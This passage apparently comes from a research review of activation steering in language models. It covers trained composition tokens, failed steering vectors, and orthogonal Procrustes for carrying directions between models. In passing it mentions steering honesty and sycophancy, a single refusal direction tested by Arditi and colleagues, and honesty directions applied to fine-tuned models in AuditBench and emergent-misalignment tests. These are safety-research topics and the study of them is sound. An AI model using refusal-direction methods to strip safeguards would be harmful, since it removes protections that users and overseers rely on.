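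The trained "and" helps most with the hardest combinations. On unseen sets of three behaviours, it raised accuracy from 33.2% to 59.5%, while the ordinary word "and" reached 47.1%. Accuracy on sets of three still depended on the order of the behaviours. The gap between the best and worst order averaged 25.5 points with tokens, 18.1 with instructions and 15.2 with both.

Whether tokens beat instructions depends on the model. On unseen sets of three, Qwen3 14B reached 68.0% with tokens and 61.4% with instructions. Llama 3 8B reached 39.5% with tokens and 40.2% with instructions, and Gemma 3 4B did slightly worse with tokens. Using both beat instructions alone in every model tested, by 12.7 points in Llama 3 8B.

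Steering vectors failed almost completely, but this is weak evidence against adding vectors in general. The steered answers averaged 1.1 for quality on a scale from 1 to 5, so the steering had broken the text, and weaker steering might have avoided that. The requirements are also exact, whereas most behaviours that researchers steer, such as warmth or sycophancy, are matters of degree. They often concern format too, which Fan and colleagues found the hardest kind of concept to steer.

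Radevski and colleagues also tested the effect of orthogonality by penalising similarity between the "and" token and the behaviour tokens. In Qwen3 4B, this raised accuracy on unseen pairs from 55.2% to 70.8% when the "and" token started as a copy of the word "and". When it started at zero, as in the main experiments, the gain was only 2.2 points. Accuracy also varied irregularly with the weight of the penalty, so the small gain may be noise.

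There is no equivalent test for activation subspaces. ORBIT can handle new combinations without training, but its gains shrank as behaviours were added. A closer equivalent would train a method on some pairs of behaviours to combine their directions, then measure control on unseen pairs and larger sets. It should also compare against written instructions, which did far better here than every other method except the trained tokens.

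### Other models

To apply a steering method to another model, researchers can either repeat the procedure to extract new directions from that model or reuse the original directions. They more commonly test the first approach, which often works, but not always. Tan and colleagues found that much the same behaviours were steerable in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. However, Robertson and colleagues found that sycophancy was easy to steer in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and much harder in a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

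Steering settings usually need to be retuned for each new model. The best layer for honesty was about a third of the way through Llama 3.3 70B and halfway through Qwen3.6 27B. Fan and colleagues found that probe directions required steering strengths more than 20 times as large in their Qwen and Gemma models as in Llama.

A direction transfers most easily between versions of the same model. Herbster and colleagues took their honesty direction from the original Llama and used it in the fine-tuned versions for the AuditBench and emergent misalignment tests. The results support the claim that the direction remained useful after fine-tuning. They don't establish the paper's stronger conclusion that fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction. If the ideal direction had rotated by 45°, the old one would still have a cosine of 0.71 with it and could have a strong effect.

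Between unrelated models, a direction first needs translating. As described at the start, one could rotate a model's whole activation space without changing its behaviour, so two models can hold the same information along different axes. A standard remedy, called orthogonal Procrustes, runs the same texts through both models and stores their activations as the rows of X and Y. It then looks for the matrix R that brings XR closest to Y, allowing only rotations and reflections. With the SVD XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, the answer is

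R = UVᵀ

A steering vector v from the first model, written as a row, becomes vR in the second.

*Atlas-Alignment* (2025) used this and other methods to translate concept vectors from a Gemma-based collection into Llama. Orthogonal Procrustes worked best at every layer tested. The vectors it translated scored on average 5.6 points lower on faithfulness to the concept than vectors computed directly in Llama. Each concept had a single vector, so this result is also evidence only about steering with one direction.

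The same matrix could translate a subspace by mapping each of its k directions. If the two activation spaces have the same size, R keeps all the angles between the directions. The mapped subspace might still not control the behaviour, because the second model's later layers could respond differently to each direction. None of the subspace studies described above tried this. They built a new subspace for each model, as Wang and colleagues did for their models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

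Another gap is model size, since none of the following studies tests a multi-dimensional subspace in a model with more than 70 billion parameters. Sharma and colleagues ablated two-dimensional subspaces in models up to that size. Lu and colleagues mapped a space of personas in a 70-billion-parameter model but steered along only one axis. Arditi and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, but with a single refusal direction. Steering requires access to activations, so for closed models only the developers, or people they give access to, could test a larger model.
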